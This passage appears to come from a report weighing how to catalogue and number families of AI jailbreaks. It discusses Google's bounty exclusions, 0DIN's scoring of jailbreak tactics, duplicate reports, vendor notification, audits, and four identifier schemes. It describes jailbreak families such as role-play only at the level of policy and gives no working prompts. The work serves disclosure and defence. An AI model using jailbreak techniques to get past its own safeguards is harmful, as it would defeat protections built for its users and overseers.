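Google also found reports hard to reproduce. Closely related models can answer the same question differently, and a problem may disappear and return as the model's tuning changes. When staff cannot repeat a result, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs once in a hundred attempts and they should keep trying. A record with dates and attempt counts might resolve this, but an identifier alone would not. Google planned to fund research into how to classify the impact of jailbreaks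 and recognise duplicates, which would be as useful to a catalogue as to a bounty programme.

### Can developers block a whole family quickly?

Google kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) asked people to report "content-based safety concerns" through the feedback tools in Google's products. These tools record details such as the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

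Google's new AI bug bounty programme pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product. It excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format" for content-related issues. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote another reason, that fixing these issues takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

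They tried the feedback tools themselves. A thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" produced no acknowledgement, and a form for legal complaints did not guarantee any action. Neither let them describe the jailbreak's method. Google has a good point about metadata, since missing version details spoil many jailbreak records. But feedback on a single answer records what the model wrote, not the idea behind the jailbreak, so Google's staff would have to work out the family themselves.

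Google claims that fixes take a long time, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class. They give no measurements, though FAR.AI's results offer some indirect support. FAR.AI describes the weaknesses it found as preventable with existing engineering, and two models withstood the same attacks. This shows that developers can achieve much better resistance, but it doesn't show how long that took or how many examples they needed.

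Davies's figures suggest that substantial progress can take months. The models that went from ten minutes to seven hours took half a year to do so, and testers could still jailbreak them at the end of it. He attributes gains in safety to investment in engineering rather than greater intelligence. Scores on capability benchmarks accounted for less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097).

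The two sides may also be describing different kinds of fix. A developer can retrain a separate filter on new examples without changing the model, whereas Google writes about training the model itself. If filters can block a family within days, its record could look much like a CVE record, with a date for each vendor's fix, but it would mostly track partial improvements if the fix requires years of work on the model.

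### Finding duplicates

Zafran makes the broadest practical case for identifiers. It says that findings about AI flaws are scattered across blogs, code repositories and advisories, and that suppliers label the same issue differently. As a result, it says, security teams struggle to remove duplicates, and scanners miss flaws because nothing specifies what they should look for. Zafran sells tools for managing such risks and gives no measurements, but the duplication is easy to confirm for jailbreaks. For example, one 0DIN disclosure has a different identifier in AVID.

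A shared number could connect different catalogues' entries for the same jailbreak family, as it did for notices about the Heartbleed bug. This benefit is well established for software bugs but only expected for jailbreak families, which lack the sharp boundaries of a piece of faulty code. If two cataloguers assigned the same jailbreak to different families, the different numbers would hide the duplicate.

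### Notifying every affected vendor

One organisation can warn several AI companies about the same jailbreaks, as CERT/CC did before publishing VU#667211. Readers could use the number to refer to the problem afterwards, but the vendors learned of it because CERT/CC contacted them.

The confidentiality terms of bounty programmes can keep a researcher from telling a second vendor about a jailbreak, even when everyone agrees what the jailbreak is. A family identifier would help a coordinator track which vendors it had told and how each had replied, but permission to share the details would help much more.

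### Comparing defences over time

Researchers can already compare models' defences without shared identifiers. FAR.AI did so with four models. MLCommons compared 39 models' ordinary safety ratings with their scores under jailbreak attack, and none did as well under attack.

0DIN has a method for comparing individual tactics. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a tactic a score from 0 to 10 based on four proportions:

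- the share of vendors it affects (25% of the score);
- the share of models it affects (15%);
- the share of forbidden subjects it can be adapted to (30%);
- "fidelity", which appears to measure the quality of the answers it obtains (30%).

In 0DIN's example, a tactic affects three of five vendors (1.5 points after weighting) and seven of ten models (1.05 points), works for two of three subjects (2 points) and has an average fidelity of 80% (2.4 points). Its total score is about 6.95.

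If vendors improved their defences until the tactic affected only one of the five vendors and two of the ten models, the score would fall to about 5.2. The score could also change if 0DIN chose different models for the comparison, so it should come with a date and a list of the models tested.

Family numbers would be most useful for combining results from different groups. Suppose one group tests role-play in January and another tests it in July. A reader who wants to know whether defences improved must first find out whether both groups meant the same thing by "role-play". If both groups cited the same numbered definition, the reader would know. The tests could still differ in the requests, the number of attempts or the method of judging answers, and no one seems to have tested how much a common label would help.

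### Audits and law

An auditor could use family numbers to state exactly which techniques a test covered. A regulator could require tests against a numbered family without publishing a working prompt. Ordinary software security has a precedent in the US patching rules for federal agencies, which in practice rely on NVD's list.

For jailbreaks this is still an expectation. The closest thing to a document that would need such numbers is FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI describes as a baseline that defines attacks a frontier model should be able to withstand. If such a standard numbered each attack family, customers could cite the numbers in contracts and testers could use them to report results.

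Numbering jailbreak families carries two risks. Developers might concentrate on the numbered families and neglect the rest. The meaning of a number could also change after a contract or law had cited it. MITRE, for example, has rewritten its definition of AML.T0054. A legal reference would therefore need to specify a version of the definition as well as the number.

### Credit for researchers

AVID's individual reports already have a field to credit the person who found a flaw. Family identifiers would add little to this, because many people contribute to a family such as role-play, and it would be absurd to credit one of them with inventing it. The credit belongs on the individual reports within a family.

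Public credit may still make official reporting more attractive to researchers, but an identifier would not provide payment or lift a confidentiality agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many researchers publish their findings on X because a bounty programme would require indefinite silence. They also cite Anthropic's warning that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

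### Four options compared

The table compares four ways to identify 20 jailbreak families that might affect 24 models.

| | CVE IDs for each model | One CVE ID per family | A separate register of families | ATLAS only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Up to 480 | 20 | 20 | 1, which already exists |
| Allowed by current CVE rules? | Probably not in most cases | Probably not in most cases | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |
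| Connects reports about different vendors? | Only with added links | Yes | Yes | Not by family |
| Shows each model's status? | Yes | Yes, if someone keeps it current | Yes, if someone keeps it current | No |
| Might trigger patching deadlines? | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Works with existing security tools? | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Partly |
| Extra cost | High | Moderate to high | High | Very low |

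CVE IDs for individual models would reach customers through systems they already use. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) makes this argument for AI flaws in general. It proposes bringing new AI vulnerability standards into the CVE program because people would accept them sooner there than in a new system. However, its examples of what the program leaves out are poisoned datasets and backdoored models, and it does not mention jailbreaks. NVIDIA accepts that backdoored models may merit CVE IDs, so the two companies disagree less than their general positions suggest. Spring and colleagues explored numbering individual models in 2020 but did not recommend it. No one appears to have argued in print for giving each model its own CVE ID for a jailbreak.

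A single CVE ID for each family would keep the advantage of existing systems and avoid hundreds of overlapping records. No one seems to have advocated this option in print. Spring and colleagues came closest when they noted that the old CVE rules seemed to require one number for a weakness in a whole training method, but they made no firm recommendation. The option would need cooperation from vendors that have already excluded jailbreaks, including OpenAI, whose policy is not to assign CVE IDs to jailbreaks.

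A separate register could define a family once and list results for each model without anyone first having to decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. Cattell and colleagues proposed a counterpart to CVE for flaws in models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse, but neither group proposed permanent numbers for jailbreak families with a status for each model. No one else appears to have defended that combination. Palo Alto Networks' point about adoption is a serious objection to a separate register, because few security tools would recognise its numbers at first and customers might never hear of them. Vendors could partly solve this by citing a family number in the references of any related CVE record.

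Using only ATLAS would take almost no money or effort and would avoid arguments about where one family ends and another begins. NVIDIA's recommendations are compatible with this approach, since the company prefers supply-chain checks, access controls and monitoring to cataloguing every statistical behaviour of a model. But NVIDIA does not discuss ATLAS, and Google's exclusion of jailbreaks concerns rewards. Until a common standard exists, Zafran advises companies to keep an internal register and label flaws with categories from ATLAS and from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a list of common risks in language-model applications. Using ATLAS alone therefore describes much of current practice, but no one seems to have defended it in print as a permanent answer.
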